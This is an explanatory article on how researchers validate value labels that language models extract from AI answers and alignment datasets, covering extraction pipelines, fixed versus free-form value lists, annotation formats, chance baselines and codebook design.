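# How People Check Machine-Extracted Value Labels in AI Alignment Datasets

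## Machine-extracted value labels and the reasons for checking them

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, a value label is a word or short phrase for a value that a text expresses, such as "honesty" or "empathy". Researchers attach these labels to AI systems' answers and training data. The collections can contain hundreds of thousands of texts, so a language model usually does the labelling. The model and its prompt together are the extractor. People then check a sample of the labels and report how often they agreed with the extractor. Readers of the study may have little other evidence for deciding whether to trust the labels.

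### From a conversation to a list of labels

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) described a labelling procedure that several later studies have reused. The researchers used it at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, to find out which values Claude's answers express in everyday use. An invented conversation is enough to illustrate the procedure.

A woman writes that her brother wants to borrow £4,000 to open a bicycle repair shop. She has the money, but he never paid back the last loan, and she doesn't want a quarrel. She asks whether she should lend it. The assistant advises her to lend no more than she could bear to lose and to put a repayment date in writing. It suggests telling her brother that the old debt still bothers her, so that it doesn't harm their relationship. It adds that only she can decide whether the shop is worth the risk.

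A filter first removes conversations in which values hardly come up. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, rates how much subjective judgment the answer requires on a four-level scale. "What's the capital of France?" is level 1 and "Should I change careers?" is level 4; only levels 3 and 4 pass. The right answer to the loan question depends on the sister, so it stays in. Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, and 308,210 of them (44%) passed.

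A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then receives the transcript with four instructions. The first is to look for places where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps her act on them. Here she wants to keep the peace, and the advice about speaking openly serves that. The second is to look for values the assistant promotes through its own choices and framing, especially where it had discretion, as when it brings up what she could bear to lose. The third is to consider anything the assistant introduces that the user never mentioned, such as the written repayment date. The fourth is to notice where the assistant reframes or redirects a request, as when she asks for a yes or a no and it hands the decision back to her.

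The model writes two or three sentences of reasoning, then either a list of labels, each one to four words long, or the word "none". Suppose the list for the loan conversation is "financial prudence, honesty, personal autonomy, empathy". Conversations in the study had an average of 4.0 labels, and only 1.4% had none.

For privacy, no researcher read these conversations, and the system dropped labels found in only one or a few of them. Huang and colleagues were left with 3,307 distinct AI values. They converted each label into a list of numbers, with similar phrases getting similar numbers, then grouped similar labels and had a language model name and describe each group. They repeated this on the groups, which produced 266 clusters, then 26, then 5: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal values. "Personal autonomy" would probably fall under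 personal values and "financial prudence" under practical ones. The researchers also checked every cluster by hand and rewrote names that seemed unclear or wrong.

Huang and colleagues define a value broadly, as a normative consideration (one about what is good or ought to be done) "that guides how a model reasons about or settles upon a response". This includes values the assistant shows through its conduct as well as those it states. In one of their test cases, a user asks an assistant to shorten the titles of some product listings, and it does. The extractor's output was "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence". With a stricter prompt that admitted only values the assistant explicitly states, the output for the same conversation was "none".

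### Free-form labels and fixed lists

These labels are free-form, so the extractor can use any phrase that seems to fit. The 3,307 labels include "filial piety" and "architectural clarity", which a list written in advance would probably have left out. The drawback is that near-synonyms count as different values. Huang and colleagues also extracted the values that users express, and the ten most common include both "clarity" (2.2% of conversations) and "clear communication" (1.4%). The number of labels can also grow quickly. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-BENCH*, extracted over 34,000 values from 22,950 prompts about public controversies and then merged them into 1,000.

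The alternative is a fixed list, and a common choice comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His original theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A 2012 revision expands the list to 19 by splitting six of these values and adding humility and face (public image). Self-direction is split into thought and action; power into dominance and resources; security into personal and societal; conformity into rules and interpersonal; benevolence into caring and dependability; and universalism into concern, nature and tolerance.

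With a fixed list, the extractor has to judge every entry. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, had a model score each text on all 19 values: 1 if the value is central or clearly implied, 0.5 for a partial signal, and 0 if it is irrelevant. They chose Schwartz's values partly because these come with definitions that a model can judge a text against. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) had models rank the three best-fitting of the ten original values from their names alone, without definitions. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) narrowed the definitions for labelling advice. Its definition of self-direction requires that the advice "meaningfully emphasizes personal judgment", so merely making a choice does not qualify. Under that rule, it is doubtful whether one closing remark that only she can decide would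 earn the loan conversation the label.

Schwartz designed his list for people, and some researchers think it suits chatbots badly. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* that it assumes an agent with coherent preferences about the world, and that its values don't show easily in conversational text. Huang and colleagues found an equivalent in their own clusters for every Schwartz value, but many of their clusters had no Schwartz equivalent. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of the values they counted, and few of the human frameworks they looked at included anything like "logical coherence". Schwartz's list also has no separate entry for honesty among its 19 values, because he treats it as part of benevolence. This makes the list less useful to anyone who wants to know whether AI systems are honest.

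Researchers often combine the two approaches. For Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, researchers merged the 3,307 free-form values by hand into 339 and had Claude mark each as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, for a total of about 105 million yes-or-no judgments. For *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used the 266 clusters instead and had a model rewrite each as a definition of 10 to 25 words.

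The choice between free-form labels and a fixed list affects how easily people can check for missing values. Anyone can say whether "financial prudence" fits the loan conversation, but it is much harder to say what a free-form extractor missed, because there is no list of values it might have found. With a fixed list, leaving a value out is also a judgment that a person can mark wrong.

### What the labels are for

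Developers use alignment datasets to train or test the values and conduct of AI systems. A typical entry consists of a prompt and two answers, a "chosen" one that a person or another model preferred and a "rejected" one. A widely used example is Anthropic's hh-rlhf, whose name stands for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback", a method in which a system learns to produce the kind of answer that people preferred. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that the team behind the dataset left out comparisons in which crowdworkers had only the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight. The data therefore record which answer was preferred but not why, and value labels are an attempt to supply the reason.

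Some researchers use machine-extracted value labels to audit a dataset. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up a fixed list of seven value categories, labelled 6,501 texts from hh-rlhf by hand, and trained a classifier on those labels to label the rest. In the hand-labelled part, information seeking accounted for 37% of the texts, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, and justice and human and animal rights together for 3%. If the labels are sound, this data contains few examples that a developer could use to train a model to care about justice.

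Researchers can also use labels to select training data, where mistakes do more harm. Arora and colleagues ran the prompt from *Values in the Wild* on both answers of every pair in four preference datasets. They used a smaller open model, Mistral-Instruct, instead of Claude, so an accuracy figure for Claude would not carry over, and they ran their own human check. For each of 15 values, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer had the label and trained models to prefer that answer, even if the original dataset had marked it as rejected. In their empathy set, this reversed the original preference in 35,352 of 66,509 pairs, or more than half.

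Suppose the loan advice is the chosen answer in such a pair, and the rejected one is a curt no. The advice doesn't acknowledge how the woman feels, so "empathy" is a doubtful label for it. But the label puts the pair in the empathy set, and a model trained on that set is rewarded for recommending written repayment dates as if that were empathy. Liu and colleagues built training sets for single values in a similar way, with 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values from six preference datasets.

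A third use is to measure models. Anthropic concluded from its 339 labels that Claude Sonnet 4.6 leans towards warmth and deference and Claude Opus 4.7 towards caution and rigour, and that Claude is warmer in Hindi and Arabic than in English or Russian. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the labeller was Sonnet 4.6, so one of the models under comparison labelled its own answers and those of other Claude models. Arora and colleagues have a related problem because they used the same extractor to pick the training pairs and to count the values in the trained models' answers. Their human annotators often confused curiosity with engagement, which also shows up as follow-up questions. An extractor that labelled every follow-up question as curiosity would select pairs full of such questions, and would then count the trained model's extra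 follow-up questions as an increase in curiosity.

### The terms that checkers use

A person can check the loan conversation in two basic ways. In verification, the person sees the machine's label, such as "honesty", and judges whether it fits the text. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) describes a check of this type, in which one author accepted 95 of 100 labels. In blind labelling, the person reads the conversation without seeing the machine's answer and writes down or ticks the values she finds. Someone then compares her list with the machine's.

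Suppose a careful reader labels the loan conversation blind and finds five values: financial prudence, honesty, personal autonomy, accountability (the repayment date) and family harmony. The extractor listed the first three, plus empathy. If the reader's list is the standard, the extractor's precision, the share of its labels that are correct, is three out of four. Its recall, the share of the values present that it found, is three out of five. Checking the four proposed labels could have exposed empathy as a mistake, but it would not show that accountability and family harmony were missing. The human check by Arora and colleagues covered only answers that already had the label in question, so they report precision. An extractor can have high precision and still miss many values.

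Chance-corrected agreement addresses a different weakness, which is that readers can match by chance. Two readers may both find honesty in the loan conversation because they find it nearly everywhere. If each marked honesty in 90 of 100 conversations, they would match in about 82 even if each had picked those 90 at random. A chance-corrected measure therefore scores 82 matches as 0, and only 100 matches as 1. Several formulas make this correction, and they differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

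### Three questions behind one figure

When a study reports that its value labels were checked and agreement was high, the claim can concern any of three things.

A label being correct may mean that people agree on it. But two readers of the loan conversation may disagree about empathy without either misreading the text, because one looks for expressions of sympathy and the other thinks careful advice is itself a kindness. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), earlier work on detecting Schwartz's values uniformly assumed that every text has one unambiguous true label. Where readers differ this way, there may be no such label, and a machine's "accuracy" then depends on whose reading is the standard.

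Agreement among people is a separate matter from their agreement with the machine, and Obi and colleagues report both. Five annotators who independently labelled the same 200 texts reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.85. Later, people who looked at 500 of the classifier's results judged 84% of them correct. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 84% is not corrected for chance. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) corrects both kinds of agreement for chance, though for topics rather than values. Two annotators sorted prompts into seven topics without seeing the machine's choice, and agreed with each other at 0.72. The machine agreed with each of them at 0.61, which is close to the human level but below it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite earlier studies of Schwartz labels in which models matched the human consensus at rates above the agreement of individual annotators.

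Neither kind of agreement shows whether the label correctly names what the extractor picks out. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* states that "Reliability is not validity". Even if everyone agreed that a text belongs under "information seeking", the largest category in hh-rlhf, the label might describe what the user was doing rather than a value of the text. In its summary of its 2025 study, *Values in the wild*, Anthropic concedes that what counts as expressing a value is "an inherently fuzzy prospect".

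The "honesty" label in the loan conversation has the same problem. The extractor and the blind reader both found honesty there, and a hundred more readers might too, but the assistant only recommended honesty to someone else. Nothing in the exchange shows whether the assistant itself is truthful. Arora and colleagues filed 31,483 pairs under honesty. If many of them are like this one, a model trained on them learns to advise people to be honest but could still make things up.

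## Choosing the question that annotators answer

Whether annotators accept "honesty" as a correct label for the loan conversation depends partly on what the researcher asks them. If they see the label and say whether it fits, most will probably accept it, because the assistant tells the woman to speak openly to her brother. If they have to name the values themselves, some won't think of honesty. Researchers also have annotators correct the machine's list, pick from a few labels without knowing which one came from the machine, or choose between two anonymous lists. These formats catch different errors, and some take annotators much longer than others.

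### Accepting, rejecting and correcting labels

A yes-or-no question takes annotators the least work. *Not What, But How* (2026) used one in an audit of language models' replies to Reddit posts. Two annotators got spreadsheets with the post, the reply and the labels that a model had given the reply. Each label had a drop-down menu with the options "correct" and "incorrect".

An annotator who checks the loan conversation this way can reject "empathy" but can't flag the missing "accountability", because it isn't on the screen. Broad labels are also a problem. "Respect" suits nearly any polite answer, so an extractor that attached it to every text would score very well. Seeing the machine's answer can also make people more likely to agree with it.

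A study with two annotators needs a rule for labels that only one of them accepts. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025), a study of social media posts about using chatbots for support, had two researchers check 162 machine-labelled instances, including labels for what the users valued, and counted a label as correct only if both accepted it. The choice of rule can change the measured accuracy a lot. If two annotators each accept 90% of labels and their rejections are independent, 81% of labels count as correct when both must accept, and 99% when one is enough.

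In a correction format, annotators also fix the labels they reject. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer yes or no for 24 emotions and similar qualities in Polish texts. Two annotators reviewed the model's answers for 40 fragments and changed those they disagreed with. They also saw the model's "no" answers, so they could add an emotion as easily as remove one, which is possible only when the list of labels is fixed.

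Langner and colleagues then hid the model's answers and had the annotators label from scratch. Agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to correction for another 160 fragments. At that rate, a budget for 300 corrected texts would cover about 200 labeled from scratch. Whether the saving is worth it depends on how much of the extra agreement came from annotators leaving the model's answers unchanged, and the trial was too small to determine that.

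### One verdict on a whole list

For *Values in the Wild*, six reviewers checked the values that a model had extracted from 80 conversations. Users had submitted these conversations as feedback; no researcher could read the main sample. The reviewers judged the whole list of values for each conversation, and their answers went beyond yes or no. Huang and colleagues didn't require exact matches, because a person would rarely produce the same phrases as the model. Each reviewer thought of the values she would have named and judged whether the model's list covered them well. She also read the model's reasoning to see whether it inferred too much or too little from the conversation.

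This can expose omissions. A reviewer who thought of accountability could fail the loan list for leaving it out. But the reviewers only had to think of their values, and the paper reports no written lists for calculating recall.

The extracted AI values matched human judgment in 98.8% of cases (± 3.3 percentage points). The figure was the same for the stricter prompt, which counts only values the assistant states. Agreement was 93.8% (± 5.6) for the values users expressed and 90.0% (± 6.7) for "response type". If each conversation got one verdict, which fits the percentages exactly, reviewers rejected one of the 80 outputs for AI values under each prompt, five for user values and eight for response type.

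Response type is a single choice from seven categories, ranging from strong support for the user's values to strong resistance. Reviewers found mild and strong support hard to tell apart. A list of four values can cover a conversation well enough even if one is doubtful, but a single category is either right or wrong. Some of the gap between 98.8% and 90.0% may therefore come from the question annotators were asked rather than the extractor.

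The filter that removed conversations without much subjective judgment shows this effect more clearly. Reviewers found that it put 97.8% of 90 conversations on the right side of the line between levels 2 and 3. For the same outputs, the figure dropped to 94.4% when the exact level had to be right.

The number of individual labels that could have been wrong depends on whether reviewers failed a list for a single wrong label. Suppose the 80 lists had four labels each, the average in the main study, for a total of 320. If reviewers failed every list that contained a wrong label, at least 316 labels were right. If they allowed one wrong label per list as long as the others covered the conversation, as many as 83 could have been wrong, and precision could be as low as 74%. With the loan list, for example, a reviewer might well pass "financial prudence, honesty, personal autonomy, empathy" as a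 fair summary but reject "empathy" if asked about it alone.

Huang and colleagues did not test whether their six reviewers agreed with each other, and they name this as a limitation. The reviewers split the coding equally, with no overlap to compare, so lenient reviewing would look the same in the results as accurate extraction.

### One label among four

Distractors test whether a label fits better than the alternatives. The annotator sees the machine's label next to others and doesn't know which is which, so she can't simply agree with the machine. If she ticks a distractor, it may be a value the extractor missed, or one that people easily confuse with the machine's label. Annotators have to read a little more per text, and someone has to choose sensible alternatives, which affect the result. For the loan conversation, "empathy" would be easy to pick out from "violence", "humor" and "deception",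 but harder to pick out from "personalization", "engagement" and "open-mindedness".

Arora and colleagues used this format for their Mistral-labelled training sets, which came from hh-rlhf, PKU Safe-RLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer 2. They drew 100 random answers from the set for each of their 15 values, and three people annotated each answer, for a total of 4,500 annotations. Annotators saw four labels (the target value and three distractors) and could tick any number, including none. The instructions were to use their own judgment and justify each tick in a short sentence.

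Mean precision was 76.67% (1,150 of 1,500 answers) when a tick from any one of the three annotators was enough to count the target value as present. Precision varied widely between values and was lowest for empathy.

Three people have three chances to tick the target, so guessing alone would produce a high figure. Suppose each annotator ticks exactly one of the four labels at random. The probability that she misses the target is 3/4, and the probability that all three miss it is

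(3/4)³ = 27/64 ≈ 42.2%.

At least one of them would therefore pick the target 57.8% of the time. The real annotators' rate of 76.67% is 19 percentage points higher, which makes it much less impressive than it sounds on its own.

The 57.8% is only a guide, because annotators could tick more or fewer labels. If each ticked two of the four at random, at least one annotator would tick the target 87.5% of the time. If each ticked nothing half the time and one label at random otherwise, the figure would be 33%. Readers need the average number of ticks per annotator to know which comparison is fair. How often annotators ticked the distractors would be even more useful, but Arora and colleagues report precision only for the target.

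The two reported random baselines, 5.89% and 29.30%, belong to a different check, in which two larger language models chose from the full list of values instead of from four. Picking one label at random would score 5.89%, and picking five would score 29.30%. The models scored 80.95% and 71.69%. Comparing the human result of 76.67% with the 5.89% baseline makes the human result look stronger than it is.

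Arora and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a label counted only if all three annotators had chosen it. The result was 77.24%, almost the same as before, but this figure excludes the 46% of answers for which the three had no choice in common. All three chose the target value in roughly 77% of the remaining answers. That is about 42% of all answers, compared with the 77% in which at least one annotator chose it.

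The strict rule gives better evidence when results are compared with chance. If three people each tick one label at random and happen to agree, they agree on the target only a quarter of the time. So when the annotators shared a view, it usually supported the extractor. They had no shared view on nearly half the answers, and a model trained on those sets also learned from these answers.

### Labelling blind

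Blind labelling from a fixed list can expose wrong labels and missing ones. It can also show whether people who disagree with the machine's label agree on a better one, which a yes-or-no check does not reveal.

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* reports a check of 1,000 Russian texts, each of which two language models had jointly labelled with one of Schwartz's ten values. Twelve annotators worked from a guide with definitions and examples, and two of them independently picked the most prominent value in each text. At least one of the two chose the models' label for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. Of the 2,000 individual judgments, 78.1% matched the models' label. All three figures describe the same judgments, but the labels would look far better in a study that reported only the first figure than in one that reported only the second. If annotators picked among the ten values at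 random, at least one would match the models' label for 19% of the texts, and both would for 1%.

The two annotators agreed with each other on 62.4% of the texts. Both chose the models' label on 61.1%, so they agreed on a different value for only 1.3%, or 13 texts out of 1,000. When the models' label failed the strict test, it was nearly always because the annotators disagreed with each other. An accept-or-reject check would have shown the rejections but not this disagreement over which value was right.

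The format forced annotators to choose exactly one value. For the loan conversation, they would have to pick among security, self-direction and benevolence, and two sensible readers who chose differently would count as disagreeing. A tick box for each value avoids this but requires ten judgments instead of one.

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* used blind labelling to set a standard for its machine labels. Two annotators recoded six features of AI answers in a sample of 100, without seeing the machine's labels. The test was whether the machine differed from each annotator more than the annotators differed from each other. This is fairer than requiring 90% agreement on a question that people themselves can't agree on. But the test is also easy to pass when the annotators are confused, so matching human agreement means little unless that agreement is reasonably high.

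Free-form labels are harder to check blind, because someone has to decide whether phrases such as "speaking openly" and "honesty" match. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when language models extracted details from research papers about text-generating systems. For 60 papers, annotators compared the model's output with their own and scored it 1 for a mismatch, 2 for a partial match and 3 for a full match. The same scale would work for values, but it adds a second round of judgment, and a vague label such as "care" could lead to many partial matches.

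When the machine extracts a label that a reader didn't write down, such as "personal autonomy" for the loan conversation, she may think the label is wrong, or it may not have occurred to her. A strict comparison counts it as the machine's mistake either way, which makes precision look worse than it is. The obvious remedy is to save her blind answers, then show her the extra labels and ask about each one.

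### Comparing two anonymous labellings

All of these formats treat the human answer as the standard. When the human labels are themselves doubtful, researchers can ask experts to judge both sets of labels. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) studied 2,530 texts from people seeking help, which had been labelled for biased patterns of thought such as all-or-nothing thinking. When two of the original annotators labelled the same text, they agreed only 33.7% of the time. Sharma and colleagues relabelled the texts with GPT-4 and showed experts the human and machine labels in shuffled order. The experts could prefer one set, accept both or neither, or call them partly right.

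The experts showed no clear preference between the two sets of labels and agreed poorly with one another. This left open whether the sets were equally good or the texts were too ambiguous for anyone to tell.

Comparison suits a team that has to choose between two extractors. It doesn't show whether the better one is good enough, unless annotators can answer "neither". It can also favour longer lists. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers compare lists of values from GPT-4 with lists from the researchers' own models for 200 everyday situations, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. Longer lists tended to be preferred on coverage, as one would expect, but also on accuracy, even though every extra value is another chance to be wrong. Two workers who judged the same pair of lists gave the same answer about coverage 67% of the time and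 about accuracy only 46%.

The study collected 4,400 comparisons for $3,168, or 72 cents each. In the same project, a simpler check in which workers rated a single list cost about 52 cents per worker per situation.

### Relevant, or right?

Sorensen and colleagues used that simpler check as part of validating ValuePrism, a dataset they built with GPT-4 in 2023. It contains 218,000 values, rights and duties relevant to 31,000 situations. The labels describe considerations for a person facing a choice, not what an AI answer expresses, so the results don't directly apply to the loan conversation. But the researchers asked people two different questions about the same dataset and got very different answers.

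For the first study, three crowdworkers each looked at the output for 3,000 situations, about a tenth of the dataset. They judged whether each value, right or duty was relevant and well explained, whether or not they shared it. All three marked 91% of the items as good. They could also write in anything that was missing, and did so 0.35% of the time.

The second study surveyed a broader group of 613 people, whom the researchers recruited with the aim of including marginalised groups. Participants judged whether they agreed with the values, rights and duties listed for 100 situations, 683 items in all. They agreed 81% of the time on average, and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time.

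The gap in approval is wider than the difference between 91% and 81%. The 91% counts only labels that three people approved, whereas the 81% is an average over individual answers. The average over individual answers in the first study was 97%, so the fair comparison is 97% with 81%. The two studies asked different questions, so one would expect a gap. For example, GPT-4 proposed a "duty of gratitude" for tipping one's landlord. A crowdworker can grant that somebody might see it that way, but only 8% of the people in the second study agreed with it.

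Both figures for missing content are hard to take at face value. The 0.35% probably understates what was missing, because crowdworkers finish sooner if they leave the comment box empty, and thinking of a missing value is hard. Sorensen and colleagues found it hard themselves, and judged their own lists to be more accurate than GPT-4's but often less broad. An empty box is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete. The 30% includes people who wrote only "Yes" when asked if a perspective was missing, and answers such as "do what is correct" that name no particular value, so researchers need to read the comments before counting them as evidence of a gap.

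Checking was also expensive compared with labelling. GPT-4 produced the entire dataset for $1,043.80, while the first study alone cost $4,680 and checked only a tenth of it. This is one reason researchers are tempted to choose the question that annotators can answer fastest.

Annotators checking value labels on AI answers have to judge whether the answer expresses the value. Someone can think that family harmony is relevant to a question about a loan, and care about it deeply, when the assistant never brought it up. If the question's wording leaves room for "could this matter here?" or "do I approve?", some people will answer one of those instead.

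### Why 98.8% does not beat 76.67%

The two studies used the same extraction prompt, but almost everything else was different. Claude's headline figure is far ahead of Mistral's, but the comparison is less fair than the shared prompt makes it look.

| | Huang and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral-Instruct |
| Texts | 80 conversations that users submitted as feedback | 1,500 answers from preference datasets, 100 for each of 15 values |
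| What a verdict covers | a whole list of labels | one label |
| Question | Does the list cover the values you would have named, and is the reasoning sound? | Which of these four values, if any, does the answer express? |
| Annotators | six people who shared the work | three people per answer, with one tick enough |
| Result | 98.8% | 76.67% |

Some of these differences favour Claude's figure. A whole list can pass with a weak label in it, and the reviewers could see the machine's answer and its reasoning, while the other study's annotators had to find the target among distractors. Accepting one tick out of three favours Mistral's figure. The choice of texts could favour either figure, because drawing 100 answers for every value gives rare values such as violence as much weight as common ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may well be the better extractor, but the 22-point gap doesn't show how much better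 it is.

The choice of question alone can change a result substantially. The loan list scores 100% if a reviewer approves the whole list, but 75% if she judges each label separately and rejects "empathy". To rank the two extractors, a researcher would have to run both on the same texts and ask the same people the same question.

### Matching the question to the use of the labels

If the labels will be used to select training data, the question should be about one label at a time. Every wrong label puts a bad example into the training set, while a missed one mostly makes the set smaller. A developer building an empathy set gains little from knowing that the overall list was a good summary, since "empathy" may be the label that was wrong. Distractors suit this use, especially if they include values that people tend to confuse with the target.

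An audit requires more than confirming the extractor's labels. If the extractor rarely labels texts with justice, the dataset may rarely express justice, or the extractor may be missing it. Checking only the few justice labels it produced can't show which is true. Annotators have to label texts without seeing the extractor's labels, and the sample has to include texts that the extractor didn't label with justice.

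When researchers use the labels to compare AI models, annotators shouldn't know which model wrote a reply, and the sample should include replies from every model. The spreadsheets in *Not What, But How* didn't name the model. But all the replies in its check came from Llama, so the result can't show whether the labelling works equally well on the other models' replies.

A single study may need more than one format. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) examined how eight language models divide their emphasis between opposing arguments. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled whether a response asserted, dismissed or didn't mention a given argument, sorted sentences by function, and tagged every word in the argumentative sentences with a role. Two annotators checked 200 items for each of these three tasks. For the first two, they labelled blind, with the same instructions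 and examples that the machine had. For the word roles, they saw the machine's tags and marked each sentence correct or incorrect. Tagging every word from scratch would have been slow.

The machine's labels for whether a response made a given argument matched those of the two annotators 93.5% and 93.0% of the time, and the annotators matched each other 90.5% of the time. The sample included 90 cases in which the machine had found no mention of the argument. One annotator disagreed with it on two of these and the other on one. These cases gave direct evidence about how often the machine missed arguments, which checking only its positive findings couldn't have provided. Blind labelling also showed that dismissed arguments were harder to label. For arguments that the machine had labelled as dismissed, it matched the annotators 80% and 82% of the time, and they matched each other 78% of the time.

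For the word roles, the annotators marked 88% and 89% of the sentences as correct. A sentence failed if even one word was wrongly tagged, so the share of words tagged correctly was probably higher, and we can't conclude from these figures that the machine was worse at this task than at finding arguments. However, the annotators could see the machine's tags when they judged them, which may have made them more likely to mark them as correct.

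## Writing the instructions and training the annotators

Annotators can apply different rules to the same question. When a researcher asks whether the loan advice expresses honesty, one annotator counts the recommendation to speak openly, while another counts only the assistant's own honesty. A third marks only values that stand out, and leaves honesty unmarked because they expect any assistant to speak plainly. All three have understood the text but interpret "expresses" differently. The codebook, which contains the written definitions and rules for applying labels, should define the term.

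### One reading or the annotator's own

Some studies should let annotators use their own judgment. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which people give their own views as they would in a survey, from prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies a single view that the researcher has written down. Descriptive annotation suits a developer who wants to know whether users find an answer empathetic, but a developer building an empathy training set has a particular kind of conduct in mind and needs annotators to look for it. According to Röttger and colleagues, most dataset creators have chosen neither approach, so their labels neither capture the range of opinion nor consistently reflect one standard.

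In their experiment, 60 people in three random groups of 20 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about "the criteria for hate speech", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

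The short definition didn't help. Annotators who had it showed no systematic difference from the personal-view group in the posts they disagreed on, so they probably fell back on their own opinions. Labeling values may differ from labeling hate speech, but a study that gives annotators a one-line definition of each value could easily end up collecting personal opinions too.

The agreement score of 0.78 shows that 20 people applied the guidelines in much the same way. The guidelines could still be bad, but a critic can read them and object. When researchers ask for personal views, low agreement isn't a defect, because it measures how much people differ, though an extractor then has no single answer to match.

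A trial run can show which approach a label needs. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) separates disagreement caused by loose criteria from disagreement over texts that support several labels. Tighter definitions and tie-breakers help with loose criteria. For texts with several good readings, researchers can let annotators choose more than one label. In the loan conversation, the disagreement over honesty comes from loose criteria. The advice can also be read as mainly about prudence or mainly about autonomy, and annotators don't have to decide between the two if they can choose both.

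### What a codebook for values has to settle

Annotators need the same rule as the extractor they are checking on whether to count implied values. For example, an assistant can show fairness by setting out several sides of a controversy without using the word "fairness". Huang and colleagues counted such implied values in their main analysis but not under their stricter prompt. If annotators count only stated values and the extractor also counts implied ones, the resulting disagreements will look like machine error.

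Annotators can disagree when guidelines don't specify which kind of meaning to label. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), twenty-four students labelled sentences from TED talks according to whether the speaker expressed a feeling, judged a person or assessed a thing. The guidelines asked for the overall meaning of each sentence, but didn't say whether to go by its explicit or implied meaning. For "You just tend to remember the occasional miss, you do", one student chose the label for judging a person and another the label for assessing a thing. The researchers partly blame their guidelines for the low agreement.

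A codebook also has to separate mentioning a value from endorsing or opposing it. Suppose an assistant tells a user that honesty is overrated and that she should hide a debt from her husband. The guidelines in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) count this answer as expressing honesty: "Even if a sentence violates the value, it still expresses it." Annotators there label the stance towards the value in a separate task. The rules that Arora and colleagues gave their annotators don't count the answer as expressing honesty, just as they don't count a closed-minded text as expressing open-mindedness. Both rules are workable, but if a developer selects training data by value and ignores the stance, an "honesty" set could include answers that recommend lying.

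Studies record stance in several ways. In *MAVEN* (2026), a study of political values in posts with images and text, annotators marked each of 12 indicators per value as supported, opposed or irrelevant. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) used a five-point scale of contradicted, absent, merely mentioned, present and central, and counted only the top two points as labels, which excluded passing mentions. *Values in News and Political Manifestos* (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues, 2024), a codebook from the European Commission's research centre, had annotators mark whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained. This is different from endorsement, because a politician who warns that a policy threatens public safety presents security as constrained while supporting it.

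Values in the subject matter can also distract annotators. For *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023), crowdworkers labelled the values behind short arguments. Some were confused when an argument's conclusion itself referred to a value, and the researchers rechecked 727 arguments and corrected the labels where necessary.

Annotators need to know whose values they are labelling. If a user asks for a prayer and the assistant writes one, "religious devotion" shapes the whole answer, but it would be odd to conclude that the assistant is devout. Huang and colleagues' reviewers ran into this case, and the paper leaves it unresolved. Devotion fits the study's definition of a value because it guides the output. The model's willingness to write the prayer also implies some acceptance, since it refuses requests for content it strongly disagrees with. But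 going along with a request is different from endorsing a view. The reviewers found the distinction clearer for short stories than for real-world material such as marketing copy. The machine had trouble with it too, and often classified Claude as strongly supporting the user's values when Claude had only written a persuasive social media post on request.

Whether annotators should label the values in text a user requested, such as a prayer, depends on what the labels are for. To measure an assistant's own leanings, annotators could skip the requested text and label only what the assistant adds to it. For an audit of training data, they should probably include the prayer, because a model trained on it learns to produce similar text.

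Ordinary good service is also hard to label, because assistants are nearly always polite and helpful. Huang and colleagues' reviewers struggled to tell normal helpfulness from cases in which Claude went "above and beyond". The researchers kept ordinary service values in their results because they considered them a large part of what Claude expresses, but that didn't give anyone a clear rule for labeling them. The extractor listed "helpfulness" in 23.4% of conversations, though Claude was presumably trying to help in far more. The extractor was in effect applying an unwritten threshold, and the reviewers could only guess what it was.

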